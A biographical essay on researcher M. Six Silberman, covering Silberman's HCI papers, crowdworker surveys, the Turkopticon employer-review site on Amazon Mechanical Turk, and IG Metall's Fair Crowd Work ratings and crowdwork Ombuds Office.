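# M. Six Silberman: a professional biography

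## What did Silberman study, and what did the early research argue?

M. Six Silberman is a software engineer, former trade union official and researcher who studies how software manages workers and how law can protect them. In 2008 Silberman and Lilly Irani founded Turkopticon, a website and browser extension that lets online workers review the people who hire them, and Silberman remained its programmer until 2020. From 2015 to 2020 Silberman also worked for IG Metall, the German trade union for metalworking and manufacturing, and then spent two years as a software engineer at Organise, a London social enterprise. According to *Our Former Students*, the alumni list of ITS-Irvine, a transport research institute at the University of California, Irvine (UC Irvine), Silberman moved to Oxford's Faculty of Law in 2022. Silberman is a postdoctoral researcher there on iManage, a project on regulating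 algorithmic management, according to the University of Oxford's profile, *Six Silberman*. Silberman's own page, *Computing and Human Rights*, also lists a lectureship at Newspeak House, a college of political technology in London.

Silberman trained in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how designers should build them. Much of Silberman's research concerns crowdwork, which is paid work, often in small tasks, offered online to a large pool of remote workers. Amazon Mechanical Turk (AMT), open since 2005, is Amazon's online marketplace for small paid information tasks. On AMT, a "requester" is a person or organisation that posts tasks and decides whether to pay for the results. Algorithmic management is the use of software and data to make or support decisions about workers, such as hiring, task assignment, pay and dismissal.

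### Education

Silberman earned a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics at Columbia University in 2007. At UC Irvine, Silberman then earned a master's in engineering with a concentration in Arts Computation Engineering in 2009 and a PhD in Information and Computer Sciences in 2015. The CV in Silberman's dissertation, *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work* (2015), lists these degrees. Bill Tomlinson and Bonnie Nardi co-chaired the dissertation committee, and Judith Gregory was the third member. Silberman dedicated the dissertation to the artist Beatriz da Costa, who died in 2012.

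Silberman's PhD in information and computer science was, in all likelihood, UC Irvine's Informatics doctorate under an older name. Peterson's *Department of Informatics*, an entry in a directory of graduate schools, lists the PhD in information and computer science among that department's degrees, and Silberman gave the department as an affiliation on papers in 2010 and 2015. UC Irvine's *Annual Report 2013-14* (2014) counts 45 doctoral students in Information and Computer Science and has no separate line for Informatics. The university's catalogue now calls the department's doctorate the Informatics, Ph.D.

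### The environmental papers

Silberman's early research was half about labour and half about computing and the environment. The environmental work began with doubts about whether computing was much help.

Around 2010, HCI researchers were bringing technology into healthcare, education, religion and environmental protection, and seldom asked whether it belonged there. In *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011), Baumer and Silberman proposed three questions to ask before building anything: whether a low-tech or no-tech approach could work equally well, whether the technology might do more harm than the situation it addresses, and whether it solves the actual problem or only a version that a computer can handle.

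Baumer and Silberman used everyday examples. In response to a proposal for temperature sensors to show gardeners where to plant tomatoes, they suggested asking the neighbours, who know the local soil and weather, which would also create no electronic waste. In another team's study, churchgoers had hesitated to use a handheld device for taking notes during services because they feared it would disturb the quiet of worship. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one, but it leaves out the disposal of the battery and does not prompt the driver to consider a bicycle.

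Both authors wanted researchers to publish findings against building as results in their own right, and to study what happens when someone takes a technology away. They did not want the field to stop building things. Eric Baumer, then at Cornell University, wrote in a blog post, *When the Implication Is Not to Design – Discussion* (2011), that the main purpose was to start a conversation. That is a reasonable way to read the paper. Judging what is "equally viable" or does "more harm" requires comparisons, but according to the paper itself, battery waste and exhaust emissions have no common measure, so two careful designers could work through the questions and still disagree.

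In *Collapse Informatics* (2012), Tomlinson, Silberman and colleagues asked computing researchers to design systems, while energy and materials are plentiful, for people who may one day live with scarcity. They took the word "collapse" from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who uses it for a society's significant loss of complexity within a few decades. Most environmental work in HCI aimed at mitigation, such as cutting emissions, and assumed that existing infrastructure would keep working. Collapse informatics aimed at adaptation to a future in which it might not. One program sketched in the paper would store chosen Wikipedia articles locally so that people could still read them after the network fails.

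The five authors admitted that nobody can interview users who live in a future that may never arrive. They proposed using computer models instead, and trials in which volunteers live under constraints such as having no electricity. Such trials can show whether a tool runs without a power grid, but they are a poor guide to how people behave once the grid has gone for good.

They also thought the work would be useful even if collapse never came, since tools for scarce conditions would also serve disaster relief and poorer regions. They cited a group of Latin American modellers who had objected, decades earlier, that such crises had already arrived for two-thirds of the world's population. Without this argument, the programme would depend on forecasts about oil depletion that were disputed even then. Tomlinson was the lead author and the credit is shared, though he and Silberman had already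 called for "apocalypse-related" design in an earlier paper together. *Collapse Informatics and Practice* (Tomlinson, Blevis and colleagues, 2013), which Nardi and Silberman co-wrote, developed the idea in a journal article.

Silberman wrote the third paper, *Information systems for the age of consequences* (Silberman, 2015), alone for a workshop at Irvine in June 2015, and the journal *First Monday* also published it. It turned from devices to the organisations that run them. Silberman argued that climate change, pollution and the loss of species rarely stop economic growth, so "limits to growth" is a misleading phrase for most of them. They are consequences of growth, which can become undesirable long before it becomes impossible. Silberman blamed the weak response to these problems on two norms, that governments try to raise gross domestic product and that firms try to raise returns to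 shareholders.

Silberman argued that a large computing system needs money and skilled people for years. In practice, this requires a formal organisation, usually a company, whose aims then limit what the software can be for. Silberman therefore advised researchers to work alongside people who face the problem, read the relevant natural and social science, and keep a system running after the paper is published. They should also train others to maintain it, expect to change course, and care more about social and ecological effects than about technical novelty.

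Silberman's advice is better supported than the diagnosis. Silberman suggested that the two norms explain a great deal, but did not test them against other explanations, such as each country's incentive to let others bear the cost of cutting emissions. The point about organisations did not depend on climate politics, and Silberman had by then spent seven years observing it on AMT. A sequel followed in 2023.

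### Who was doing the work?

Programmers can reach AMT's workers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. Silberman, Irani and Ross (2010) objected that people who hired crowdworkers too often treated them as "just an API call". That year, the three also published a survey with Andrew Zaldivar and Tomlinson, meant to find out who these workers were.

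For *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010), Ross, Irani and colleagues posted their questionnaire on AMT as an ordinary task that paid $0.10 and took about two minutes. They ran it four times in 2009, with between 512 and 878 respondents each time, and added two surveys from 2008 by Panagiotis Ipeirotis of New York University, with 300 and 1,010 respondents. The six samples spanned 20 months.

The workforce had changed quickly, with workers in India rising from 5% of respondents in November 2008 to 36% a year later. By then nearly a third of respondents reported household incomes below $10,000 a year, while 41% held bachelor's degrees and another 18% graduate degrees. About 27% of Indian workers and 14% of American ones said they sometimes or always needed AMT income "to make basic ends meet". Workers earned just under $2 an hour on average, and 18% spent more than 15 hours a week on the site.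 HCI researchers were using AMT as a cheap source of test subjects, and Ross and colleagues pointed out that the field had hardly any vocabulary for discussing the questions of labour and livelihood this raised.

Ipeirotis (2010), in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, found a similar mix in a separate survey: about 50% of workers lived in the United States and 40% in India. In a blog post, *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), Ipeirotis attributed the change to Amazon starting to pay Indian workers in rupees and to the recession leaving many households short of cash.

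These figures are now out of date, and some were doubtful from the start. Silberman and colleagues knew in 2010 that people who answer surveys on AMT might differed from people who do not, and more than half of their November 2009 respondents did surveys more often than any other task, but they concluded that this had not driven the results. Workers loudly disputed the wage figure, and five years later Silberman largely agreed with them. A small group did most of the work on AMT, and its members knew how to avoid low-paying tasks, including low-paying surveys. So the $2 figure might roughly describe the average worker, but it far understated what the average task paid. Experienced workers often reported $6 to $12 an hour. The mix of countries had also swung back by April 2015, when 75% to 80% of respondents lived in the United States, according to figures from Ipeirotis that Silberman cited.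 It remained true that a minority of workers needed the money to live on, and Silberman built the dissertation around that minority.

### The dissertation's argument

Silberman argued in the dissertation that the people who design and run online labour markets should take workers' concerns far more seriously. In 2015, Silberman was already using the term "algorithmic management" there to describe how requesters, the customers in these markets, used their own software to post tasks and decide on payment, which let them recruit thousands of workers within hours.

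Silberman made five points. The first was that some crowdworkers are casual, while others are professionals who do most of the work and live on what they earn from it. The second, which follows from the first, was that workers who rely on this income should count as stakeholders alongside customers and shareholders.

The third concerns how workers think. Silberman called them "situatedly rational", meaning that they calculate, but rules, norms and other people's expectations shape what they want, and they may try to change those rules. This went further than "bounded rationality", a common correction to the textbook model of people as selfish maximisers with full information, which grants that people have limited knowledge and limited powers of calculation. A selfish maximiser who learned how to slip past a requester's quality checks would use the trick, but professional workers on AMT scolded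 colleagues who shared such tricks, because they wanted requesters to get good work and keep coming back.

The fourth message describes the market as "polycentric", a term Silberman took from the political economist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. A polycentric system has several centres of decision that are formally independent but affected by one another's decisions. Suppose that workers on a forum warn one another about a faulty task, and experienced workers stay away. The requester notices that results are slow or poor, looks for the reason, finds the forum and repairs the task. The market has corrected itself without any action by Amazon. Ostrom distinguished norms from rules, which attach consequences to breaches, and Silberman thought that workers' forums turned "pay fairly" from a norm into a rule. The term appears again in a 2025 article on "polycentric work", which the University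 of Oxford lists among Silberman's joint publications.

Finally, Silberman asked research funders to support work that combines software building, fieldwork and theory with open questions of value, such as who gains, who loses and what anyone should do about it.

### Should dependent workers count as central stakeholders?

Most of the argument depends on the second message. Silberman's case for it is partly moral. Many professional workers said they could not get other jobs because of family care, poor health or where they lived. One wrote in 2008 that choosing whether to work on AMT also meant choosing whether to "eat or not eat, pay bills or not pay bills". Silberman also makes the commercial argument that a market damages itself when it drives out its most reliable workers.

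The standard reply is that nobody is forced to use AMT, and that a platform leaves people better off if it offers them their best available option. Silberman answered that a small fraction of requesters posted most of the tasks, and that no general-purpose rival had become a serious competitor to AMT in nearly ten years. When power is this concentrated, a worker's decision to stay is weak evidence that the pay is fair. This answer gives less support to the claim that the platform should provide the remedy, because some of what traps these workers, such as ill health or a lack of local jobs, is a matter for governments.

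Silberman conceded that some workers would prefer the existing flexibility, risks included, to a more regulated arrangement with more security. A less discussed difficulty is that the moral argument is about workers who depend on the income, while the commercial one is about workers who do most of the tasks, and these groups only partly overlap. In the 2010 survey, Indian workers were about twice as likely as Americans to need the money, yet by Silberman's account most of the professionals lived in the United States. Some of those professionals believed that anyone earning less than $6 an hour was inexperienced or not working hard. A platform that consulted only its busiest workers might therefore hear few people speak up for the worst paid. Much of the evidence for workers' public spirit also comes from forums, which probably attract the more cooperative workers.

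None of this refutes the claim that dependent workers deserve a say, but it does mean that a platform would have to choose carefully whom to ask. Silberman did not think asking was enough, because requesters are the paying customers and any operator will be tempted to favour them. Silberman wanted workers to have formal power over a market's design and administration that managers could not easily get around, and suspected that a nonprofit, a cooperative or a B Corporation (a company form with duties beyond shareholder returns) would protect that power better than a firm funded by venture capital. Such markets barely existed at the time. Researchers at Stanford and UC Santa Cruz had only just set out to build a crowdwork platform without AMT's faults.

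## How did Turkopticon work, and what did it change?

Turkopticon let AMT's workers warn one another about requesters. Silberman and Irani created it mainly because a requester could refuse to pay for finished work and still keep it. They were trying to give workers some power over the market from outside it, years before Silberman wrote about giving workers formal power over a market.

### How AMT handled work and pay

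Until Amazon closed AMT in September 2026, a requester could post a task there, or thousands of copies of one with different data, and set a price, a time limit and conditions for who could take it. Workers searched the task list, previewed a task and accepted it, and could return it if it turned out to be broken or slow. Once a worker submitted the result, the requester approved or rejected it. If the requester did neither, AMT approved it automatically within 30 days. Most tasks paid less than $0.50, according to *Operating an Employer Reputation System* (Silberman and Irani, 2016), and Amazon charged the requester a fee of 20% to 45% on top.

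Rejection was meant to stop workers from rushing through tasks and submitting junk, and Silberman and Irani thought it did this fairly well. But requesters already had the work when they decided whether to pay. Under the 2026 version of Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, the requester owned the work as soon as the worker performed the task, while a rejection cancelled the payment. The agreement required "good cause" for rejecting work, but Amazon took no responsibility for resolving disputes. The rejection form asked for a reason but accepted "X". Silberman and Irani concluded that AMT had in effect legalised wage theft, because nobody could tell a dishonest rejection from an ordinary one.

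Honest requesters made mistakes too, because many of them let software decide whom to pay. A program might send the same photo to two workers and, if their labels differed, send it to a third to break the tie. The outvoted worker got nothing, even if their label was right.

A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the percentage of their tasks that requesters had approved. Other requesters used this rate to filter applicants. Suppose a requester rejects 80 tasks from each of two workers with clean records. A newcomer with 200 approvals drops to 200 out of 280, or about 71%. A veteran with 20,000 approvals drops to 20,000 out of 20,080, or about 99.6%. If the next requester requires 95%, the veteran still qualifies, while the newcomer needs another 1,320 approvals without a single rejection. Irani explained in *Turkopticon* (2025), a history of the project, that workers in that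 position often had only the worst-paid tasks available to rebuild their rates. Sherry Stanley, an AMT worker who later became Turkopticon's lead organiser, once found more than 80 rejections on her dashboard from one requester, who never replied to her.

### Building the site

Turkopticon grew out of an art project about the ethics of using people as parts of a computer system. Irani had posted a survey on AMT as an ordinary paid task, asking what a workers' "Bill of Rights" should contain. Of the 67 people who answered, 35 said requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Only 7 explicitly asked for a minimum wage or a minimum payment per task. Several wanted a union, and several others said they disliked unions. Irani and Silberman explained in their 2013 conference paper *Turkopticon* that they designed the site around the complaints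 workers shared.

They built a prototype in October 2008 and launched it in January 2009, which is probably why accounts of the founding differ. Turkopticon's *Breaking News*, a 2024 announcement, dates the founding to 2008, and Irani dates it to 2009. The name plays on the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching, but on Turkopticon the workers would watch the requesters.

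Reviewers scored a requester out of five on four things:

- **Communicativity:** how well the requester responded to messages and concerns.
- **Generosity:** how well the tasks paid for the time they took.
- **Fairness:** how fairly the requester approved or rejected work.
- **Promptness:** how quickly the requester approved work and paid.

They also had to write a comment, partly so that readers could judge whether to believe them. The founders kept the four scores separate because workers wanted different things. For example, some needed their money quickly and others did not mind waiting.

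Workers could see the ratings without leaving AMT. The browser extension searched each AMT page for links containing a requester's ID, put a small button beside the requester's name and fetched the average ratings in the background. When a worker moved the mouse over the button, the ratings appeared with links to the full reviews and to a form for adding one.

Turkopticon needed reviews to be useful, so Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company later renamed CrowdFlower, paid workers to write the first 300. Its co-founder Lukas Biewald thought the information would reward good requesters, and he considered CrowdFlower one of them. By 2016 CrowdFlower had more low ratings than any other requester on the site.

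For the first two years nobody moderated the reviews. The founders then invited the most prolific reviewers to do it, and posted their names on a worker forum for a week in case anyone objected. Any user could flag a review, and a second flag from a moderator hid it. The founders decided against open voting because requesters could create accounts, or hire AMT workers, to vote down negative reviews. To protect reviewers from retaliation, the site showed only part of their email addresses and later allowed screen names.

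Both founders looked after the community and worked with the moderators. Silberman was in practice the lead programmer and database administrator. Irani also interviewed requesters and attended crowdsourcing conferences and meetups, which supplied much of the evidence for the 2013 paper.

### Why were the workers invisible?

That paper won a best-paper award at CHI, the main HCI conference. In it, Irani and Silberman argued that AMT depended on keeping workers out of sight. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had presented the service in 2006 as "human-as-a-service", and requesters dealt with web forms and code rather than people. This helped requesters see themselves as builders of new technology and forget that they were also employers.

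It also affected how they handled complaints. Dahn Tamir, a large requester, told Irani that the time spent looking at a worker's email cost more than the work itself. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up treated complaints as a sign that the company's checking software might need adjusting, but rarely reversed the decisions workers complained about.

Tamir's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that even a requester who is aware of the workers has little reason to spend five minutes on a dispute over three cents. Turkopticon was a reasonable answer to either problem, because it made workers' complaints public and gave requesters a reason to respond to them. One requester told the founders that a bad reputation on the site made it practically impossible to attract people who would do good work.

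### Did the reviews help?

When Irani and Silberman wrote the 2013 paper, workers had installed the extension more than 7,000 times. By January 2016 the site had 56,000 accounts and 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. About 35,000 people used the extension, but in an average month only about 1,000 workers posted reviews. They posted about 5,000 in total, and a dozen or so people posted more than 50 each.

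Irani later wrote that 20,000 workers a month used the site to write reviews at its peak. That figure makes more sense if it includes people who only read reviews. Krista Pawloski, a Turkopticon organiser, wrote in the In These Times article *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* that the site had collected a little over half a million reviews by October 2026. If 20,000 people had each written even one review a month, the site would have reached that total in about two years.

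The best evidence on whether the reviews were any good comes from *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2018). The three economists, who had no part in building the site, ran two experiments and analysed a series of server crashes.

In the first experiment, the economists created 36 requesters on AMT. They gave some of them 8 to 12 good ratings on Turkopticon, gave others 8 to 12 bad ones, and left the rest unrated. The well-rated requesters recruited workers about 50% faster than the unrated ones and twice as fast as the badly rated ones. Using another study's estimate of how AMT workers respond to wages, the economists estimated that a badly rated requester would have had to offer almost three times the pay to recruit as fast as a well-rated one. Silberman and Irani called the research "ethically fraught" but instructive. The economists had posted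 ratings for made-up employers on a site that workers were using to choose real jobs.

The second experiment produced the study's best-known result. One research assistant picked tasks at random from requesters with good, bad or no reputations, and a second did the work without knowing the requesters' reputations. The advertised pay per task was about the same across the three groups, so a worker could not have found the better requesters by looking at prices. But after accounting for the time each task took and for rejections, the economists found that requesters with good reputations paid effective wages 40% higher than those with bad ones.

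The experiment found a 40% gap in pay between good and bad requesters, which does not mean that Turkopticon raised pay by that much. A worker could earn more by switching from a bad requester to a good one. The experiment did not test whether bad requesters improved, and the server crashes give little sign that they did. When Turkopticon went down, little-known requesters with good ratings lost workers and well-known ones gained them, but badly rated requesters were largely unaffected. Benson and colleagues inferred that these requesters were already relying on workers who did not check the reviews.

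They estimated that about 55% of people looking for jobs on AMT used Turkopticon. So it probably helped those workers and small, honest requesters a good deal, but did little for the other 45%, who could still end up with the jobs that Turkopticon users had learned to avoid.

### Problems the founders reported

Silberman and Irani acknowledged that the site never defined what a score of five for pay meant. At first this was useful, because workers developed shared standards by comparing notes, but newcomers did not know those standards. In late 2013 a worker complained on Reddit about reviewers who gave top marks to tasks paying $1 an hour. The founders had also noticed that $2 an hour might look generous to a worker in India and far too low to one in the United States. In autumn 2015 they had a draft of a new form for reporting facts, such as how long a task took and whether the requester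 paid, so that the site could calculate an hourly wage. The form was still not in use when they published the 2016 paper.

Some users harassed or threatened requesters. In one case a graduate student had apparently blocked workers from repeating a survey, not knowing that a block could put their accounts at risk. A reviewer warned others away, and someone else posted the student's personal details and urged people to complain about the "scam". The student received threatening messages, sometimes dozens in a day. Silberman and Irani removed the details after a month of emails, and described this as an unprecedented use of their power as administrators. They also heard of workers who used the threat of bad reviews to make requesters pay for bad work.

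Requesters cheated too, by reviewing themselves. Turkopticon could not check whether a reviewer had worked for the requester, or was a worker at all, so the moderators had to judge from clues such as email addresses and past reviews. The team behind Dynamo, a separate site where AMT workers organised campaigns, had found a way to link the site's accounts to AMT accounts, but Amazon had disabled that method by November 2015.

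Amazon could have solved some of these problems itself. It knew every requester's rejection rate, and at least one worker had asked AMT's staff to display the figures, but it had not done so by 2016. Meanwhile its support staff were sending workers to Turkopticon. Silberman's dissertation opens with a February 2015 email in which an Amazon employee recommended the site to a worker as a place to share best practices. Volunteers and research grants kept the site going, and Irani wrote that burnout was endemic among its maintainers.

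The founders had hoped that Amazon would build its own protections. In the 2013 paper they admitted that Turkopticon might be helping to legitimise AMT by making it safer to use. By 2016 they saw a dilemma with no obvious solution. A platform has the data and staff to run a good reputation system, but its income depends on keeping customers happy. An independent group doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it lacks the data and the money. The founders suggested, among other things, making platforms pay for a system that somebody else runs.

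They also criticised themselves, because Turkopticon left most decisions to its small group of operators. Silberman was at IG Metall by then, and the union's platform ratings drew on these lessons.

### Workers take over

Irani led the transfer of power to workers, which began in 2019. She raised grant money and invited everyone who had ever contributed to Turkopticon to a series of workshops about its future, including how it could continue once she and Silberman could no longer maintain it. Forty workers took part. The original plan was to hire a professional organiser, but the group decided to spend the money training workers and their allies to organise. From then on, only AMT workers could vote on key decisions.

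The software was harder to hand over. Irani recruited two workers to learn web programming but soon found that the system relied on several layers of code that take years to master. A second attempt, using off-the-shelf publishing and database tools, failed because the tools were either too rigid or too expensive. In the end, volunteer engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees, maintained the code under the workers' direction. The site moved from university servers to ones that the workers' committee controlled.

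In 2020 the committee surveyed workers about what to tackle first, and the overwhelming majority agreed that "mass rejections", in which a requester rejected a large batch of work at once, were unfair. In a 2021 petition, the committee asked Amazon to limit how many rejections could count against a worker's approval rate when a requester rejected everything, and suggested ten a day. Under that limit, the newcomer with 200 approvals and 80 rejections in one day would have fallen to about 95% instead of 71%. The committee also asked Amazon to consult the worker forums about other solutions. It accepted that requesters should be able to reject work, and did not ask Amazon to make them pay for what they rejected.

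A few thousand people signed. Amazon's staff wrote back and met with the committee over three years but never committed to anything. In 2022, during the campaign, a requester called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of an error in its own code. The lost pay came to about $700 in total, so for many workers the damage to their approval rates probably mattered more. Six months later Amazon acknowledged that the rejections were wrong but refused to compensate the workers or repair their records. According to Pawloski, its staff said they could not remove the rejections.

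The organisers had more success with individual cases. They helped more than 1,000 workers reverse mistaken account suspensions, Pawloski wrote, and sent Amazon a weekly report on requesters with low approval ratings. This work was useful, but unless donors paid for the organisers' time, it was also more unpaid support for Amazon's marketplace.

### After AMT

By 2024 most of the data work behind AI had moved from AMT to other companies, and many AMT workers had accounts on several platforms. In May 2024 Turkopticon announced that it would support all data workers and continue its campaign on AMT. In 2025 two of its organisers contributed to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the Alphabet Workers Union-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. According to Turkopticon's review of its year, those two and a third organiser also ran a workshop on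 the difficulties of leading a worker-run organisation.

Amazon stopped accepting new AMT customers on 30 July 2026 and closed the marketplace on 30 September. Krystal Kauffman, who had succeeded Stanley as Turkopticon's lead organiser, reported in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that only a fraction of users saw the banner announcing the closure in late August, and that most of the workers Kauffman came across heard about it from one another. Requesters could still reject work after the closure. Amazon gave them until 30 October to decide on the last submissions, after which AMT approved the rest automatically (*Closure FAQs*, 2026).

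The extension no longer has a task list to add ratings to. That October, Pawloski wrote that the organisation had begun helping workers on other platforms before the closure, but had kept handling AMT payment problems and suspensions until then.

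## What did Silberman do at the German union IG Metall?

Silberman joined IG Metall in 2015 and worked in its Crowdsourcing Project until September 2020. Silberman and Irani give the job title as project secretary. The job involved organising workers, communicating with the public, coordinating research and advising lawmakers on digital labour platforms. These platforms are companies whose websites or apps match workers with paid tasks and set terms for the work.

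### Why would metalworkers care about crowdwork?

Many of IG Metall's members work in research, engineering and IT departments, and the union had spent years fighting the outsourcing of their jobs. Christiane Benner, then on its executive board, saw crowdwork as the next step in that outsourcing. In *Crowdwork*, a book of essays by unionists, researchers and workers, Benner (2014) gave three reasons for unions to get involved: conditions in online work affect everyone else's conditions; online work is paid work, so it needs rules that balance the interests of both sides; and without such rules, working life could return to what it was at the start of the industrial age.

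The first reason probably mattered most to members with secure jobs. Benner pointed out that platforms already existed for every stage of a company's production chain, so no department was "safe". Germany regulated factory piecework well, but online piecework had no such rules and often paid €5 an hour or less.

The book included a chapter in German by Irani and Silberman on Turkopticon, so the union published Silberman's work before hiring Silberman. Turkopticon also inspired faircrowdwork.org, which Vanessa Barth, Benner and colleagues launched in 2015 as a site for reviewing platforms. Silberman arrived after both had come out, according to *Rating Working Conditions on Digital Labor Platforms* (Harmon and Silberman, 2019).

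IG Metall's leaders welcomed crowdwork, provided it was "socially responsible", and wanted to say what that meant, though many workers and platform operators expected the union to try to stop it. But the project team did not know how many people in Germany did this work, what they earned or how much they relied on it.

Silberman also reported on surveys about what crowdworkers might want from an organisation, each with 40 AMT workers, in *Four small surveys on Mechanical Turk* (Silberman, 2017). The workers most wanted a nonprofit that would press requesters to pay more, talk to Amazon, and take up members' cases with requesters who behaved badly or did not pay. They would have paid about $5 a month for the most important benefits. Legal advice, a standard union service, mattered less. The samples were small, but the answers suggest these workers wanted someone to bargain for them.

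### Fair Crowd Work

On the first version of faircrowdwork.org, visitors rated platforms from one to five stars on pay, tasks, communication, evaluation and technology. Union lawyers separately checked each platform's terms of service. The site attracted journalists, policymakers and other unions more than workers. Nobody could verify that a reviewer had worked on the platform, and the star ratings were as ambiguous as Turkopticon's had been.

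Silberman redesigned the site with Ellie Harmon, an independent contractor who, like Silberman, had trained in HCI research. They describe themselves as equal contributors. IG Metall paid for the work together with the Austrian Chamber of Labour and the Swedish white-collar union Unionen. The new site, Fair Crowd Work, offered advice and union hotlines for workers, background for journalists and policymakers, and a prominent button for joining a union.

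Harmon and Silberman stopped asking workers for star ratings and instead gave them a 95-question survey about their experiences. In 2016 and 2017 they recruited respondents through the platforms, which made it likely that the respondents worked there and that each answered only once. The survey took 25 minutes on average and paid €10, or $10 on American platforms, because they considered answering it work and wanted even slow, careful respondents to earn at least €15 an hour.

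On AMT, workers took all the places within minutes. Harmon and Silberman suspected that they had mostly reached professionals who used software to find well-paid tasks. They reposted the survey at $2 and explained in the posting that everyone would get an $8 bonus. They also screened out earlier respondents without blocking them, since a block might have alarmed them. This time the places took several hours to fill.

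To rate a platform's pay, they asked workers what they had earned in the past week and how many hours they had worked, including time spent looking for tasks. For example, a worker who reported €90 and 15 hours had earned €6 an hour. They then converted the platform's median hourly wage into stars. A platform got half a star if the median was below €2.50 and another half star for each further €2.50, up to 4.5 stars at €20. It got five stars if the median was €25 or more.

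The other four ratings came mostly from averaging answers, with "never" worth one star and "always" worth five, or the reverse for questions about bad experiences. An invented platform might score as follows:

| Rating | Survey results | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| Pay (P) | Median wage of €6 an hour | 1.5 |
| Communication (C) | 3 for management, 2 for clients, 1 for other workers because half or more say official contact is impossible | 2 |
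| Evaluation (E) | Average of 3, minus 1 because clients need not give good reasons for bad ratings | 2 |
| Tasks (K) | Average of 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Technology (T) | Answers split evenly between "yes" (5) and "it's complicated" (3) | 4 |

The overall rating R counts pay twice, because German crowdworkers had told the union in a 2016 survey that pay mattered more to them than anything else:

R = (2P + C + E + K + T) / 6

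For this platform, R is (3 + 2 + 2 + 3.5 + 4) / 6, or about 2.4, which rounds to 2.5 stars.

Even with double weight, pay counts for only a third of the result. A platform that paid less than €2.50 an hour but scored five on everything else would get 3.5 stars. That is hard to reconcile with a union's idea of good work, and requiring a minimum pay score for any rating above two stars would have prevented it. Harmon and Silberman called the formula a political statement about what counts as good work, published every step and invited others to improve it. They wrote that they were fine with platforms trying to game the ratings by raising pay.

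Fair Crowd Work lists 12 platforms, six of which have star ratings. AMT, Clickworker, CrowdFlower and Mylittlejob each have 2.5 stars, Prolific has 3 and Upwork has 3.5. Upwork's higher rating calls for some caution because it is based on 23 freelancers whom Harmon and Silberman invited individually. Nearly all of them had high success ratings and had earned at least $1,000 on the platform.

In the simpler terms-of-service check, each platform gets a positive or negative mark on five points: whether clients can refuse to pay, whether the platform can change its terms unilaterally, whether workers may fix rejected work, whether they may contact clients, and whether they may contact one another. AMT failed the first three. All 12 platforms passed the last two, so those marks do not help a worker choose a platform.

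Harmon and Silberman drafted a more demanding version with more than a dozen criteria and a total score out of 100. On rejected work, a platform would get "bad" if it did not require a reason, or if it gave workers less than a day to redo the task or no chance at all. "Acceptable" would generally require a clear explanation and at least one day for another attempt. "Good" would also require a review by a person, and "exemplary" a binding decision by a neutral third party, with no punishment for workers who won. AMT would have got "bad", since it had already failed the older test on fixing rejected work. The draft was unfinished when the article came out, and the site's reviews use the five older marks.

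Fair Crowd Work seems to have been more useful for putting pressure on platforms than for guiding workers. Harmon and Silberman reported that several platform operators had changed their terms after seeing the union's ratings, and that people cited the site in policy debates from Berlin to Geneva. Workers did not rely on it every day, as some had relied on Turkopticon.

### The Code of Conduct and the Ombuds Office

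Three German platform companies, clickworker, Streetspotr and Testbirds, published a voluntary Crowdsourcing Code of Conduct in July 2015, as they announced in *Leading crowdsourcing companies present self-imposed Code of Conduct* (2015). IG Metall then helped to revise it. According to Heiland (2022), in *Die Ombudsstelle Crowdwork*, the union's contributions included the principle that platforms should use local wage standards as a guide. The signatories agreed to treat those standards as one factor in setting prices, which is a much weaker commitment than a minimum wage.

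Eight platforms signed the new version in 2017: Testbirds, clickworker, content.de, Crowd Guru, Streetspotr, AppJobber, Digivante and ShopScout. Jovoto and Textbroker joined in 2019, and a merger between Streetspotr and ShopScout left nine members. Clickworker is the only member with a star rating on Fair Crowd Work. Its 2.5 stars match AMT's, though the survey was probably too early to show any effect of the revised code.

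In November 2017 the union, the platforms and the German Crowdsourcing Association set up an Ombuds Office to settle disputes and monitor compliance with the code (IG Metall, *Ombudsstelle für Crowdworking-Plattformen vereinbart*, 2017). A labour court judge chairs its five-member panel. The other members are a crowdworker and representatives of IG Metall, a platform and the association, so workers and companies are equally represented.

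A worker must first try to settle the matter with the platform, and can then file a complaint online for free. IG Metall's staff anonymise the case and ask the platform to reconsider it. If that fails, the platform writes a statement, the worker can reply, and the panel discusses the case by phone and decides unanimously. It aims to finish within three months. Workers outside Germany can also complain, so the office can take cases that national labour law often doesn't cover.

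The office took 31 cases by the end of 2018. According to Ombuds Blog's *German Crowdsourcing Ombuds Publishes First Annual Report* (2019), mediation resolved 20 of them and three were still open. That leaves eight that ended in some other way. By the end of 2020 the total was still only 48. Heiland's interviewees said that most disputes never reached the panel, and that both sides had accepted every solution it proposed. The panel also recommended wider changes, such as an advisory board that would let workers help shape how a platform organised its work.

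These reports are encouraging, but Heiland interviewed no workers, only seven people from platforms, two from IG Metall and one from the association. Nobody knows how many crowdworkers had heard of the office or thought it worth using.

The panel's powers were also narrow. It could help workers enforce an existing contract but could not negotiate pay, so it was unclear how anyone would apply the local wage standard. It could not impose sanctions, and a member platform could leave at any time. Heiland counted nine members, mostly small and medium-sized, among more than 500 platforms active in the European Union. Some platform representatives said they would turn away from the scheme if it gained more power. Heiland also warned that settling individual disputes could reduce the political pressure over pay without resolving the issue.

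Publicity was also patchy. WageIndicator's *How a code of conduct can empower workers in the gig economy* found that only two of eight member platforms mentioned the Ombuds Office, and only Testbirds clearly presented the code on its website. The scheme has since gained at least one member, the freelance marketplace ComeUp, whose help page, *Crowdworking Code of Conduct*, explains how to complain.

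Silberman's own contribution is hard to separate from the team's. Ombuds Blog (2017) credits the Crowdsourcing Project as a whole with the union's input to the revised code. Testbirds started the initiative, and IG Metall coordinated the later meetings and ran the Ombuds Office's administration. One platform representative told Heiland that the companies and workers either could not do this work themselves or would not give it the priority it needed.

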